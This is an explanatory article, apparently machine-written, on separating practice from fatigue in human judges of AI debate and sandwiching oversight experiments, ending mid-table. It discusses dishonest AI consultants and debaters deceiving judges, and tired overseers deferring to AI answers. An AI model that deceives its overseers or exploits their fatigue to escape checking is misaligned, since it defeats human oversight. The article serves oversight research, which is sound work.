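# Study designs that separate practice gains from fatigue in repeated AI oversight sessions

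## Why a judge's accuracy trend is hard to read

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than the people who check their work. In many proposals, a person called the judge makes the final decision about which answer to a question is right. Researchers test these proposals by giving judges questions whose answers someone else already knows and counting how often the judges choose correctly.

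Debate is one such protocol. Two experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. The hope is that telling a lie is harder than exposing one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no gain. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 as a way to test such protocols. Non-experts work with an AI system that outperforms them, and researchers score the result against a standard provided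 by experts who can verify the answers.

Whether judges improve with practice matters to the case for debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can settle. They left open whether people are above that threshold. If people fall short, the remedies they listed include teaching and the possibility that judges "may improve with practice". If judges do improve, results from first-day judges understate what debate can do, and keeping the same judges on is worthwhile. If they mostly tire, it is better to end their sessions earlier.

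Existing debate studies do not easily separate the effects of practice and fatigue. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 human judges, but each saw only one debate, so their data cannot show how a judge's accuracy changes from one debate to the next. Michael and colleagues examined the errors in their human debates and found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong decisions and had stopped after a single round in 25%. Both novices and tired, experienced judges would make these mistakes.

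### One judge and forty debates

Suppose a judge decides 40 debates, ten a day for four days. Her time on task is the number of minutes she has worked, or items she has judged, since her last real break. Her cumulative experience is the number of items she has completed since joining the study. When she opens her 23rd debate, on the third day, her time on task is two items and her cumulative experience is 22.

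A practice gain is an improvement that comes from doing the task and remains after a rest. A judge shows one if she decides the opening debates of day four more accurately than equally hard opening debates on day one. Fatigue is a loss of performance that builds up during work and fades with rest. For example, her accuracy might fall between the first and tenth debates of the day, then recover by the next morning. Warm-up is an improvement within a session that she partly or wholly loses over the break, so she may need a debate or two each morning to get back into the reading. In a study with only one session, warm-up and practice gains look the same because there is no later session to show whether the improvement lasted.

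Vigilance decrement refers more narrowly to a fall in the detection of rare targets as a monitoring session goes on. It would apply to a judge searching 40 transcripts for the two that contain a forged quotation. According to *Readability Research* (2021), a review of the study of reading, people often conflate this decrement with fatigue, although it is a distinct effect that grows with time on task. A debate study with two candidate answers, each equally likely to be right, has no rare target. Checking the output of a mostly reliable AI system is closer to monitoring for rare targets.

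### Masking

Suppose the judge decides all 40 debates in one sitting. The number of debates she has judged in total then always equals the number she has judged since her last rest, so her results alone can't separate the effect of practice from that of tiredness. If each debate adds 0.3 of a percentage point to her chance of being right through practice and removes 0.3 through tiredness, she starts and finishes at 70%. By the last debate she has gained almost 12 points of skill, which would show after a night's sleep, but her accuracy curve is identical to that of a judge who neither learned nor tired. This effect, called masking, can also be partial. If tiredness removes only 0.2 of a point per debate, the curve rises by about four points and understates the learning by two thirds.

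*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) reports a flat curve of this kind. In the experiment, 251 judges read pairs of short opinion pieces and picked the one they thought a human had written. All the writers had access to the same chatbot, and the two in each pair differed only in whether they had seen a warning about AI detection. Judges picked the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87% of pairs in the early third of their responses, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the late third. Tabach concluded that there was no clear fatigue effect and that judges got neither better nor worse.

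The figures support the claim that net performance stayed level, but they can't rule out fatigue unless we know that nobody was improving at the task. Judges averaged only about eight pairs each, so there may have been little fatigue or improvement. The trend is also less certain than the decimals suggest, because with about 670 responses in each third, chance alone could hide a change of roughly five points in either direction. The measure is a choice rate, which is looser than accuracy because, by design, neither piece in a pair was the work of an unaided human.

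Researchers sometimes attribute a change in performance to practice or fatigue based on the direction of the change. *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* (2024) had 20 people tell real faces from generated ones, and told them their accuracy at the halfway point. All 20 were faster in the second half, and 13 were more accurate. The paper attributes the speed to fatigue and the accuracy to familiarity with the task. But practice usually makes people faster too. And if each person's accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would occur about a quarter of the time.

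### Mimicry

Masking hides learning that took place. In mimicry a judge's work gets worse and the curve goes up.

The simplest route is deferral, that is, accepting the AI system's answer without checking it. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone and the AI is right 75% of the time. Fresh, she defers on 30% of items; tired, on 80%. Assume that deferral is unrelated to item difficulty, so that both accuracy rates hold equally on the items she defers on and the items she decides for herself. If *D* is the share of items on which she defers, then

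accuracy = 0.75·*D* + 0.60·(1 − *D*) = 0.60 + 0.15·*D*

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on her own and defers to an AI that is right 75% of the time. She scores 64.5% if she defers on 30% of cases and 72% if she defers on 80%. Her accuracy rises by 7.5 points between the two, although she has learned nothing and is doing much less of the checking she was there to do. Even if fatigue reduced her unaided accuracy to 50%, she would still score 70% at the higher deferral rate.

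The change in the score depends on how much better the AI does than the judge on the newly deferred items. Suppose she scores 60% by knowing one item in five and guessing on the rest, and she defers only where she would otherwise guess. If the AI is right on 75% of those items, the same rise in deferral takes her from 67.5% to 80%, which is higher than either she or the AI would score alone. If she instead defers mainly where the AI is persuasive and wrong, her score falls, so the rise in deferral does not mimic a practice gain.

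Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that something like selective deferral explains an earlier, more hopeful sandwiching result. On the factual questions in that earlier study, people who held longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. In their own experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to a model. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% with the model's help, while the model by itself scored 75%. A participant who copied the model's original answer every time would therefore have scored higher than the average participant did with its help, so a judge who gradually came to defer completely would appear to be improving.

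The arithmetic above assumes, but does not show, that tired judges defer more. The assumption is plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. It is a position paper, however, and does not estimate how quickly deferral rises over an afternoon.

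Rising deferral does not prove fatigue either, because deferral can also change in people who are not tired. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing debt-collection cases, warns that over-reliance or under-reliance may develop over weeks and months, and that users may recalibrate as they discover the tool's strengths and weaknesses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by Stevenson that court judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A judge who has seen enough correct answers to conclude, rightly, that the AI is usually right will also defer more, but she has learned about the AI's reliability, not about weighing arguments.

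Fatigue in the comparison group can also look like practice gains. In a hypothetical study, judges with an AI assistant score 72% throughout a long session, while unaided judges, who do all the reading themselves, fall from 62% to 55%. The gap grows from 10 points to 17 because the unaided judges tire, and a break would return it to 10. Anyone who plots only the gap will wrongly conclude that the aided judges are learning to use their assistant. Plotting the groups separately shows the unaided judges' decline, although a flat line for the aided judges could still hide practice gains offset by fatigue.

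### Sensitivity and criterion

The deferral example is one case of a more general ambiguity. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions between two responses, distinguishes sensitivity, how well a judge tells true from false, from criterion, how readily the judge gives one of the two answers. In consultancy the two responses are accepting the consultant's answer and rejecting it. Let *H* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and *F* the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Under the usual assumption of two normal curves with equal spread,

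sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A *d′* of zero means that the judge cannot tell the two apart, and a negative *c* means a lean towards accepting.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a judge's discrimination (*d′*) has changed or only her willingness to accept answers. Suppose a judge in a consultancy study, where half the consultants are wrong, begins by accepting 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. Her accuracy is 70%, and her *d′* is about 1.3. Later she becomes warier and accepts 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 74%, but her *d′* is still about 1.3. If she were judging an AI system that is right 75% of the time, the same shift would lower her accuracy from 80% to 74%, and the reverse shift would look like learning.

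Splitting a judge's accuracy by whether the consultant argued for the correct answer largely separates sensitivity from criterion. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges with an AI consultant were right 74% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 87% when it argued for the wrong one, which gives a *d′* of about 1.8 and a lean towards rejecting the consultant's answer. With human consultants, judges leaned towards acceptance. They did much better when the consultant was honest, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Comparing the same split between early and late sessions would show whether sensitivity or criterion had changed.

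A judge's accuracy needs to be measured both on questions where the model is right and on questions where it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. These participants were more often right on questions where the model was wrong, but the study found no significant benefit to overall accuracy. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Judges who were simply less inclined to accept the model's answers would also catch more of its errors, but they would reject more of its correct answers.

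In debate, the criterion is a judge's lean towards one position, for instance towards whoever speaks second. If the correct answer falls equally often on each side, a judge who loses this lean will score better even if her sensitivity has not changed. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on the definition, but it is different from getting better at following arguments.

### Other things that move a trend

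Several factors outside the judge can also affect the accuracy trend, including the difficulty of the items. *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025) reports no reliable change in accuracy over trials in which participants recognised objects through simulated prosthetic sight. Because every participant had seen the images in the same order, the authors declined to read this as evidence about learning or fatigue. Later images might have been easier or harder than earlier ones.

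Prompts, models and protocols also change while a study is running. Michael and colleagues collected sessions from February to August 2023, adding consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and their pool of participants changed over those months. They showed everyone the correct answer after each debate, so any improvement among their judges may depend on feedback that a working overseer would not get. Their participants served as both debaters and judges, and regular feedback sessions covered tactics for both roles, including how a dishonest consultant might deflect a request for evidence. If debaters and consultants improve at the same time as judges, the judges' accuracy may not rise even though they have become more skilled.

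Finally, some judges quit early. In Tabach's experiment, people began 315 judging sessions and finished 76. Tabach compared thirds of each judge's own run, which keeps the same people in every third, but in a plot of average accuracy against trial number, the mix of judges can change as people quit. If half the judges are right 60% of the time and half 80%, and the weaker half quit after 20 debates, the average rises from 70% to 80% at the 21st debate even though no judge's accuracy has changed.

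## What has to vary for learning and fatigue to be told apart

Suppose a judge's chance of deciding a debate correctly depends on her skill when she joined the study, the difficulty of the debate, her cumulative experience and her time on task. The simplest equation with all four in it is

log-odds of a correct judgment = *skill* − *difficulty* + *b*·*E* + *g*·*T*

*E* is cumulative experience and *T* is time on task, both counted in completed items, so both are zero when she starts her first debate. The coefficient *b* is the practice gain from each item, and *g* is the change from each item worked without a break, which is negative if she tires. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance of being right, 0.85 means 70% and 1.65 means 84%. Adding effects on this scale, unlike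 adding percentage points, can never push a probability above 100%.

Because the equation describes only accuracy, increasing deferral to the AI can also make *b* positive. Fitting the equation separately to items where the AI is right and items where it is wrong would reveal this.

### One unbroken session

In a single sitting *E* and *T* are always equal, and the equation shrinks to

log-odds = *skill* − *difficulty* + (*b* + *g*)·*E*

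The results can show the sum *b* + *g*, but not the separate values of *b* and *g*. When the sum is zero, the two effects mask each other completely. Using ten times as many judges would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it would not help separate *b* from *g*.

A judge with *b* = 0.02 and *g* = −0.02 who starts at log-odds of 0.85 (70%) would still be at 70% after forty debates in one sitting. After a night's sleep, *T* would return to zero while *E* stayed at 40, so her log-odds would be 0.85 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.65 and she would begin the next day at 84%. A judge who neither learned nor tired would begin it at 70%.

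### Four sittings and a rival explanation

Now give the same judge four sittings of ten debates, with a night's rest after each. She starts the sittings at 70%, 74%, 78% and 81%, and within each one her accuracy is flat. All the improvement appears at the breaks. (If she tired faster than she learned, accuracy would fall during each sitting and jump back up afterwards, and the plot would look like the teeth of a saw.)

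Two accounts fit these four numbers equally well. On the fatigue account, the judge learns while she works, fatigue hides the learning, and rest reveals it. On the break account, she neither learns nor tires at work, and her log-odds go up by 0.2 at every break, perhaps because she thinks about debating tactics in the evening or because sleep helps. In that case *b* and *g* are both zero, and a day with one debate would be followed by the same gain as a day with ten. The four sittings start at 0.85, 1.05, 1.25 and 1.45 on either account. No statistical test can tell the two apart, because they make identical predictions for every item.

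The two accounts predict different results when the length of a sitting changes. Suppose the judge decides 20 debates before her first break. On the fatigue account, *T* drops from 19 to 0 after the break and *E* rises by one, so her log-odds jump by 0.38 + 0.02 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 on the break account, as before. The table shows what each account predicts for three ways of dividing up forty debates, with one more rest and a test at the end.

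| Schedule | Fatigue account: accuracy in each sitting | Fatigue account: rested test | Break account: accuracy in each sitting | Break account: rested test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting of 40 | 70% | 84% | 70% | 74% |
| Two sittings of 20 | 70%, 78% | 84% | 70%, 74% | 78% |
| Four sittings of 10 | 70%, 74%, 78%, 81% | 84% | 70%, 74%, 78%, 81% | 84% |

A study that used only the schedule in the bottom row could not tell the accounts apart, however large it was. Adding another schedule makes this possible. To distinguish the 74% and 78% that the accounts predict after a first sitting of 20, a study would need roughly 2,200 rested judgments in each of two groups (one with sittings of 10, one with sittings of 20), at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, and more if judgments by the same person resemble each other. Distinguishing 74% from 84% after a single sitting of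 40 would take only about 270 in each group.

Researchers in motor learning disagree about whether people improve after a rest because they learned during it or because they recovered from fatigue. *Probabilistic Motor Sequence Yields Greater Offline and Less Online Learning* notes that this improvement used to be called "reminiscence", and cites the view that learning and recovery usually combine, which makes them hard to separate. In *Mechanisms of offline motor learning at a microscale of seconds*, Bönstrup, Iturrate and colleagues (2020) had 389 people type a five-key sequence in ten-second bursts with ten-second rests. Over the first five bursts, typing speed rose by 1.31 keypresses a second, of which 1.24 came from changes across the rests and 0.07 from changes during typing. Bönstrup and colleagues then halved the bursts to five seconds, which should have reduced the gains across the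 rests if those gains were only recovery from fatigue. The gains did not shrink, and the paper concludes that people were learning during the rests.

Gupta and Rickard (2022), in *Dissipation of reactive inhibition is sufficient to explain post-rest improvements*, varied the length of both the bursts and the rests, and reached the opposite view. "Reactive inhibition" is the learning literature's term for a slowing that builds during continuous practice and fades in breaks. After a final five-minute rest, people who had practised in longer bursts or with shorter breaks improved more, as expected if they had built up more fatigue. Gupta and Rickard concede that a revised account based on learning during breaks would also fit, because people who have had many long breaks may have already gained what rest can add. Planning is a third possible source of the jump after a rest. Das, Karagiorgis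 and colleagues (2025), in *Micro-offline gains do not reflect offline learning during early motor skill acquisition*, found that people restart faster partly because they plan their first few keypresses before they begin. This head start need not depend on how long they had been typing, so it could remain when the bursts were halved, even without any learning during rest.

Judges read for minutes at a time and rest for hours, so the numbers from finger-tapping studies are a poor guide to how judges perform. The logic of the designs still applies, as does the warning that a jump in performance after a break may combine several effects.

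### When every sitting has the same length

Many studies fix the length of a session, for good practical reasons. If every sitting has *K* items and *s* is the number of the current sitting, then

*E* = *K*(*s* − 1) + *T*

If each sitting has ten debates, a judge on the third debate of her fourth sitting has already judged two debates in that sitting (*T* = 2) and 32 overall (*E* = 32). Any two of *E*, *T* and the sitting number *s* determine the third.

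This would be harmless if session number had no effect of its own. But plenty can change from one sitting to the next: the gains of the break account, forgetting between sittings, a weekly update to the AI debater, a slow loss of interest in the study. Add a term *c*·(*s* − 1) for all of that together. Now choose any number *v*, add it to *b*, subtract it from *g*, and subtract *K*·*v* from *c*. The additions cancel at every item, so the predictions do not move. With sittings of ten, the judge's record fits all of the following equally well:

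- *b* = 0.02, *g* = −0.02, *c* = 0 (she learns and tires)
- *b* = 0, *g* = 0, *c* = 0.2 (only the breaks help)
- *b* = 0.03, *g* = −0.03, *c* = −0.1 (she learns and tires faster, and forgets a little between sittings)

Demographers know this as the age-period-cohort problem. They want to say whether people differ because of their age, the year they were surveyed, or the year they were born. Fosse and Winship (2019) explain in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that the difficulty arises because age equals period minus cohort. The three slopes can therefore shift together by one arbitrary number without changing the fit. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives this result by adding to the model a combination of the three variables that always equals zero. The problem in judging is closely parallel, with *T* corresponding to age, *E* to period, and the judge's experience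 at the start of a sitting to cohort.

Demographers have worked on this problem for decades. Fosse and Winship complain that researchers too often drop one or two of the three variables (age, period and cohort) without mentioning the identification problem. A debate researcher could easily do the same. In four sittings of ten, the correlation between *E* and *T* is only about 0.25, so a regression on those two alone will run normally and return an estimate for each, but the estimates are right only if *c* is zero. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2019) makes the general point that nobody can estimate the linear parts without strong assumptions about at least one of the three variables.

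The data can still answer some questions. Fosse and Winship show that bends in the three effects are identifiable even though the slopes are not. If judges' accuracy held steady for the first fifteen debates of every sitting and then dropped, researchers could tell when the drop happened, but they still wouldn't know the underlying straight-line trend. Forecasts are also unaffected as long as the schedule stays the same. All three sets of coefficients in the list predict that the judge will be 84% accurate at the start of a fifth sitting. A team can therefore ignore the problem if it only wants to predict how its judges will do next week on the same timetable, but not if it wants to change the timetable.

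Assumptions about the sign of an effect can narrow the answer further. Suppose that judges improve by 0.01 per debate within sittings of ten debates, and that each sitting starts 0.2 above the one before. If working without a break never helps, *g* is at most zero and *b* must be at least 0.01. If nothing that changes between sittings makes judges worse, *c* is at least zero and *b* is at most 0.02. The practice gain then lies between 0.01 and 0.02 per debate, with no further modelling. For the judge who is flat within each sitting, the same reasoning gives a range from zero to 0.02, so she may have learned nothing from the work. Warm-up weakens the argument, because continued work may well help during the first few debates of a sitting.

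The judging problem is easier than the demographers' in one respect, because a researcher can choose how many debates each judge completes in a sitting, while nobody can change a person's year of birth and hold her age and the date fixed. If one judge goes home after five debates and another stays for twenty, the number of debates a judge completed in earlier sittings, *E* − *T*, is no longer a fixed multiple of the number of earlier sittings, and *b*, *g* and *c* can all be estimated.

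The lengths of the sittings have to differ by a lot. McCormick (2021), in *Multi-Level Multi-Growth Models*, simulated a similar problem, in which children take the same test about once a year and so gain age and practice together. When all the children started at the same age, the correlation between age and practice was 0.998, and standard errors were about 14 times larger than they should have been. Analyses that included both variables detected a real practice effect in only 12.6% of the simulated studies. When children started at different ages, the correlation fell to 0.38, and the same model with the same 750 observations detected the effect every time. McCormick concludes that the study design has to separate the two effects because a statistical model alone cannot. For judges, sittings that vary between nine and eleven debates would be nearly useless, because the jumps predicted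 by the fatigue account, 0.18 and 0.22, differ by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The researcher should also assign session lengths, preferably at random. If judges stop when they feel tired, session length depends on fatigue, which the study is meant to measure.

### Gains that appear only after a break

Varying the length of sittings disposes of a break account in which every rest adds the same amount. It can't dispose of one in which the gain at each break depends on how much work came before. Rewrite the two time terms of the basic equation as

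*b*·*E* + *g*·*T* = *b*·(*E* − *T*) + (*b* + *g*)·*T*

With *b* = 0.02 and *g* = −0.02, the last term vanishes, leaving 0.02 for every debate the judge had completed before her last break. A judge who never tires, but whose experience turns into skill only when she rests, at 0.02 per debate, would show exactly the same pattern. She would gain 0.2 after a sitting of ten debates and 0.4 after a sitting of twenty, as the fatigue account predicts, so no timetable can separate the two accounts.

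Attempts to separate learning from fatigue by modelling have had little success. Gupta and Rickard (2024), in *Comparison of online, offline, and hybrid hypotheses of motor sequence learning*, fitted finger-tapping data with a model that allowed learning during both practice and breaks. In their best-fitting model, breaks accounted for 100%, 0%, 89% and 78% of the learning in four groups that differed only in their schedules. They treat these figures as preliminary because the model did not recover a known split well from simulated data.

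Oversight researchers can use *b* to measure practice gains without settling this question, because in both cases doing the task causes the improvement and the improvement survives a rest. It remains uncertain whether the judge tires, which affects how long a sitting should be. One way to find out is to test people who have nothing left to learn. Das and colleagues gave some participants key sequences that never repeated, so that they could not learn any particular one. Their typing still slowed within each ten-second burst and recovered after each rest. A debate study could use experienced judges whose rested accuracy has stopped rising. If their accuracy still falls towards the end of a long sitting, delayed learning can't be the reason.

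### What the equation takes for granted

Even with well-chosen session lengths, the estimates of *b* and *g* depend on three assumptions: breaks allow full recovery or the model accounts for any remaining fatigue, items are exchangeable across positions, and the effects of practice and fatigue are additive.

*Recovery.* The equation sets *T* back to zero after every break, as if the judge returned fully rested. Suppose instead that each break removes only half the fatigue she has built up. In the example with four sittings of ten, she would start the sittings at about 70%, 72%, 75% and 78%, instead of 70%, 74%, 78% and 81%. A regression that assumed full recovery would estimate *b* at 0.014 instead of the true 0.02, and would understate fatigue by the same amount. Leftover fatigue hides learning much as a single long session does.

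Gupta and Rickard's 2024 model has a separate term for fatigue that remains after a break and builds up from one bout of practice to the next. In the model, this fatigue slowed people by about 1 millisecond per bout in the group with short bouts and long breaks, and by 19 milliseconds per bout in the group with long bouts and short breaks. The model still depends on the assumption that a five-minute rest before the final test cleared all of this fatigue. The groups with long bouts ended up with lower estimated skill, and Gupta and Rickard could not tell whether these people had learned less or were still tired after the rest. A longer rest before the final test is the obvious precaution.

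A rest can also be too long. Gupta and Rickard assumed that nobody forgot anything during breaks, which is reasonable over five minutes but doubtful over a month. Oravecz, Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for retest effects in cognitive testing*, studied older adults who did 16 days of short cognitive tests and repeated them about a year later. Their model includes a warm-up term because people tend to begin the second round below their earlier best. If a judge loses some skill between sittings and the model doesn't account for it, the estimate of *b* will be too low. If she only needs a debate or two to warm up, her first items will understate her skill. Excluding those items, as Gupta and Rickard did with the first sequence of every bout, removes most of this problem.

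*Exchangeable items.* The difficulty term can account for hard and easy debates only if difficulty is unrelated to position. Suppose every judge sees the same forty debates in the same order, and each is harder than the last by 0.02. The increase in difficulty cancels the practice gain exactly, and the rested judge is still at 70% on the fourth day. Changing the session lengths doesn't help, because difficulty rises in step with *E* on every schedule. If the hard debates instead tend to come late in each sitting, the regression will attribute their difficulty to fatigue. Items also aren't exchangeable when judging one helps with another, as when two debates concern the same story. The remedy is to vary which items each judge gets, and when, by random assignment or counterbalancing.

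The equation assumes that the effects of practice and fatigue add up in log-odds, so ten debates without a break lower a judge's log-odds by 0.2 whether the judge is a novice or experienced. That lowers accuracy by 4.4 percentage points from a starting point of 70%, but by 2.9 points from 84%. A researcher who plotted raw accuracy might therefore report that experienced judges tire less, even though they tire equally on the log-odds scale. The log-odds scale also has a flaw, because it allows predicted accuracy to fall below chance. A judge who started at 70%, lost 0.02 per debate and learned nothing would fall below 50% after 43 debates, whereas a real judge choosing between two answers could still average 50% by guessing.

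Experience may change how fast people tire, and demographers disagree about how to handle effects that depend on each other. According to Fosse and Winship, every interaction added to an age-period-cohort model leaves one more quantity that the data can't determine. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) calls it a conceptual error to assume independent, additive effects. *Modeling the evolution of age and cohort effects in social research* lets the effect of age change over time and treats a cohort effect as the accumulated effect of each period on people at each age. Except in special cases, the data are enough to determine that model, which fitted 150 years of Swedish death rates far better than an additive one. Judging studies can avoid much of this difficulty by giving some judges their longest sitting in the first week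 and others in the last, so that researchers can estimate fatigue separately for novices and for experienced judges.

The most troublesome failure of additivity occurs when fatigue slows learning. Suppose a debate adds 0.02 to a fresh judge's log-odds, and that this gain shrinks by 0.0005 with each debate since her last break. Forty debates in one sitting then add 0.41, and four sittings of ten add 0.71. On a rested test, the judge who took no breaks scores 78% and the judge who took breaks scores 83%. They have the same *E* and the same *T* but differ in skill, so the number of items judged no longer measures what they have learned. Breaks would also appear to teach something, as on the break account, although all the learning took place during work.

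The evidence on whether fatigue impairs learning comes mainly from motor tasks. Gupta and Rickard (2026), in *Spaced practice and reactive inhibition have limited or no effects*, found little or no sign of it in finger tapping. They report that earlier studies of other motor skills had produced every possible result, and that a 1988 meta-analysis by Lee and Genovese concluded that practice with little rest does impair learning. They also note that spacing out practice reliably improves memory for facts and words. A judge who gets better at debates is probably remembering facts such as which evasions dishonest debaters favour and which quotations are worth checking, so the finger-tapping result is weak support for assuming that tired judges learn as much as fresh ones.

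## What debate and sandwiching studies recorded about time and experience

Debate and sandwiching studies were designed and scheduled mainly to test whether the protocols work, not to separate practice gains from fatigue. But two of them kept the same judges for months, so they are the natural place to look for a learning curve.

### Seven months at New York University

Michael and colleagues employed 19 people between February and August 2023 and paid them an hourly wage that did not depend on their scores. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Together they completed 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 debates with GPT-4 on both sides and 76 consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant, which averages about 22 sessions per participant.

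If practice improves judging, it should have done so in the study by Michael and colleagues, who gave judges feedback to help them correct their mistakes and become as effective as possible with a limited amount of data. After every session, judges learned the right answer and filled in a form asking why they had been right or wrong and how sound their reasoning had been. A leaderboard ranked them by average score. Earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which used questions from the same dataset but at most two turns of debate, had not significantly improved accuracy. Michael and colleagues cite their longer debates, the judges' freedom to ask questions and a wider gap in knowledge as likely reasons for their better result. Months of practice with feedback could also have contributed, but comparing the two studies can't isolate that effect.

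Some of any improvement would be due to coaching rather than practice. In regular feedback sessions, participants reviewed debates that had gone wrong and shared advice. One tip was to ask an AI debater to summarize the whole story, since a model arguing for the wrong answer may reveal the right one. A judge who improved by using this tip would have improved as much if she had judged no debates that month. Coaching and judging experience both increase over time, so better performance in later sessions could come from either.

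Time on task is even harder to reconstruct, because debates were often spread over several sittings. Participants could log in and take a turn whenever they liked, though the team also set aside hours each week to help debates move faster. In one published transcript, the judge complains that debater A has not mentioned any weapons. Debater A protests that his first quotation refers to "a cache of small arms", and the judge concedes and apologizes, "not sure where I was mentally last week". At least a few days therefore separated two turns of the same debate, and the judge may have been tired at one and fresh at the other, so fatigue in such a study should be measured per turn. Cumulative experience is also hard to reconstruct, because the same people read stories and wrote arguments as debaters. An afternoon of debating is tiring and may teach a person a good deal about judging, but a count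 of debates judged would not reflect either effect.

The same number of items can involve different amounts of work. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0, and debates were about two thirds as long. Ten consultancies therefore involve much more reading than ten debates, so an estimate of fatigue per item would combine two different workloads.

### Debates first, consultancies later

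In the main comparison, judges were 84% accurate in human debates and 74% accurate in human consultancies, but the debates began in February and the consultancies only in June. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this left the data imperfectly controlled. Condition is partly confounded with calendar time, because the consultancies came later on average, when judges had done more work.

General practice would make consultancy look better than it is. Suppose that each item judged adds 0.02 to the log-odds of a correct judgment, as in the earlier examples, and that judges had on average judged ten more items before their consultancies than before their debates. Practice would then have raised the consultancy score by 0.2, to the observed 1.05 (74%). With the same experience as in the debates, judges would have scored only 0.85 (70%) in consultancies, and the true advantage of debate, at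 84%, would be 14 points instead of 10.

Unfamiliarity with consultancy would have the opposite effect, lowering judges' accuracy in that format. When the regular feedback sessions began, participants were already quite experienced with human debates but still new to consultancy. The 96 human consultancies come to about five per participant, so many judges may still have been working out what to ask a lone consultant when the study ended. If that inexperience lowered their accuracy by 0.4 in log-odds on average, judges who knew the format would have scored 81%, and the gap with debate would shrink to three points. With both effects at once, consultancy accuracy would be about 78%. These effect sizes are hypothetical, and the real ones could be larger or smaller. The published accuracies don't show which effect was stronger, and the original difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

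Coaching also makes debate and consultancy harder to compare. The feedback sessions focused on consultancy and on AI debaters, so judges had help with consultancies that they had not had with their early debates. However, the human consultants attended the same sessions and learned how to mislead.

Michael and colleagues checked whether a changing mix of judges could explain the result. They fitted a regression in which the log-odds of a correct judgment depend on the condition, the judge, and how well that judge does in that condition. The log-odds were 0.7 lower for human consultancy than for human debate (p = 0.0487). For a typical judge, this means about 75% accuracy in consultancy and 86% in debate. This addresses the objection that better judges happened to work on the debates.

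The statistical model has no term for the date or for the number of items a judge had completed. It assigns each judge one level of skill for the entire seven months, so someone who was right 70% of the time in March and 85% in August would enter as a single average. The adjustment for each judge in each condition can't distinguish a judge who is permanently bad at consultancy from one who is merely new to it.

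That adjustment's variance was 0.3 for human consultancy and 0.6 for AI debate, but 2.8 for AI consultancy, where judges within one standard deviation of the average ranged from roughly 53% to 97% accuracy. Michael and colleagues read this as variation in skill. Some of it could reflect which judges had already discovered how to draw revealing answers from GPT-4. Participants averaged four AI consultancies each, so it could also be largely noise.

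A simpler check, using only dates, would compare the consultancies with human debates from June onwards, if enough took place, so that both conditions covered the same months. This would remove most of the advantage from general practice, though judges would still be unfamiliar with consultancy. The two AI conditions are already closer in time, since both began after the AI debaters arrived in July. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, which was not a significant difference. But GPT-4 was a much weaker debater than the students, so this result can't establish how timing affected the human comparison. A model with separate terms for experience in each protocol, described in a later section, would be a better test.

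### Ten experiments in eleven weeks

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of reading question but had language models do all the debating. The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation company, trained them, and kept 21. The judges spent more than a thousand hours making 6,476 judgments, an average of more than nine minutes each.

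Khan and colleagues took the opposite approach to feedback from the New York study. To reduce learning effects, they told judges nothing about their results after the initial training. This makes sense when the aim is stable judges. It also resembles real oversight more closely, since nobody can tell a working overseer the right answer to a question that only the AI can solve. The approach is also useful for studying fatigue, because if judges really learn nothing, *b* in the basic equation is close to zero and learning does not mask a downward trend within a sitting.

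Judges can probably still learn something without being told the answers. The software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and a judge could notice on her own that some debaters repeat the same quotation three times. After the fourth experiment, 13 of the 16 judges who returned a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. The questionnaire cannot show whether they worked that way from the first day or came to it gradually.

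Khan and colleagues ran ten experiments between 9 November 2023 and 26 January 2024. In the static version of a protocol, the judge reads a finished transcript, while in the interactive version the judge can question the debaters. The third column of the table gives the number of judgments made in earlier experiments, divided by 21. It is only a rough guide to cumulative experience because it leaves out training and assumes each experiment ended before the next began.

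| Start | Judgments | Earlier judgments per judge | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 567 | 0 | GPT-4 debaters; static and interactive |
| 15 November | 152 | 27 | GPT-4-Turbo; a second model picks the best of four drafts |
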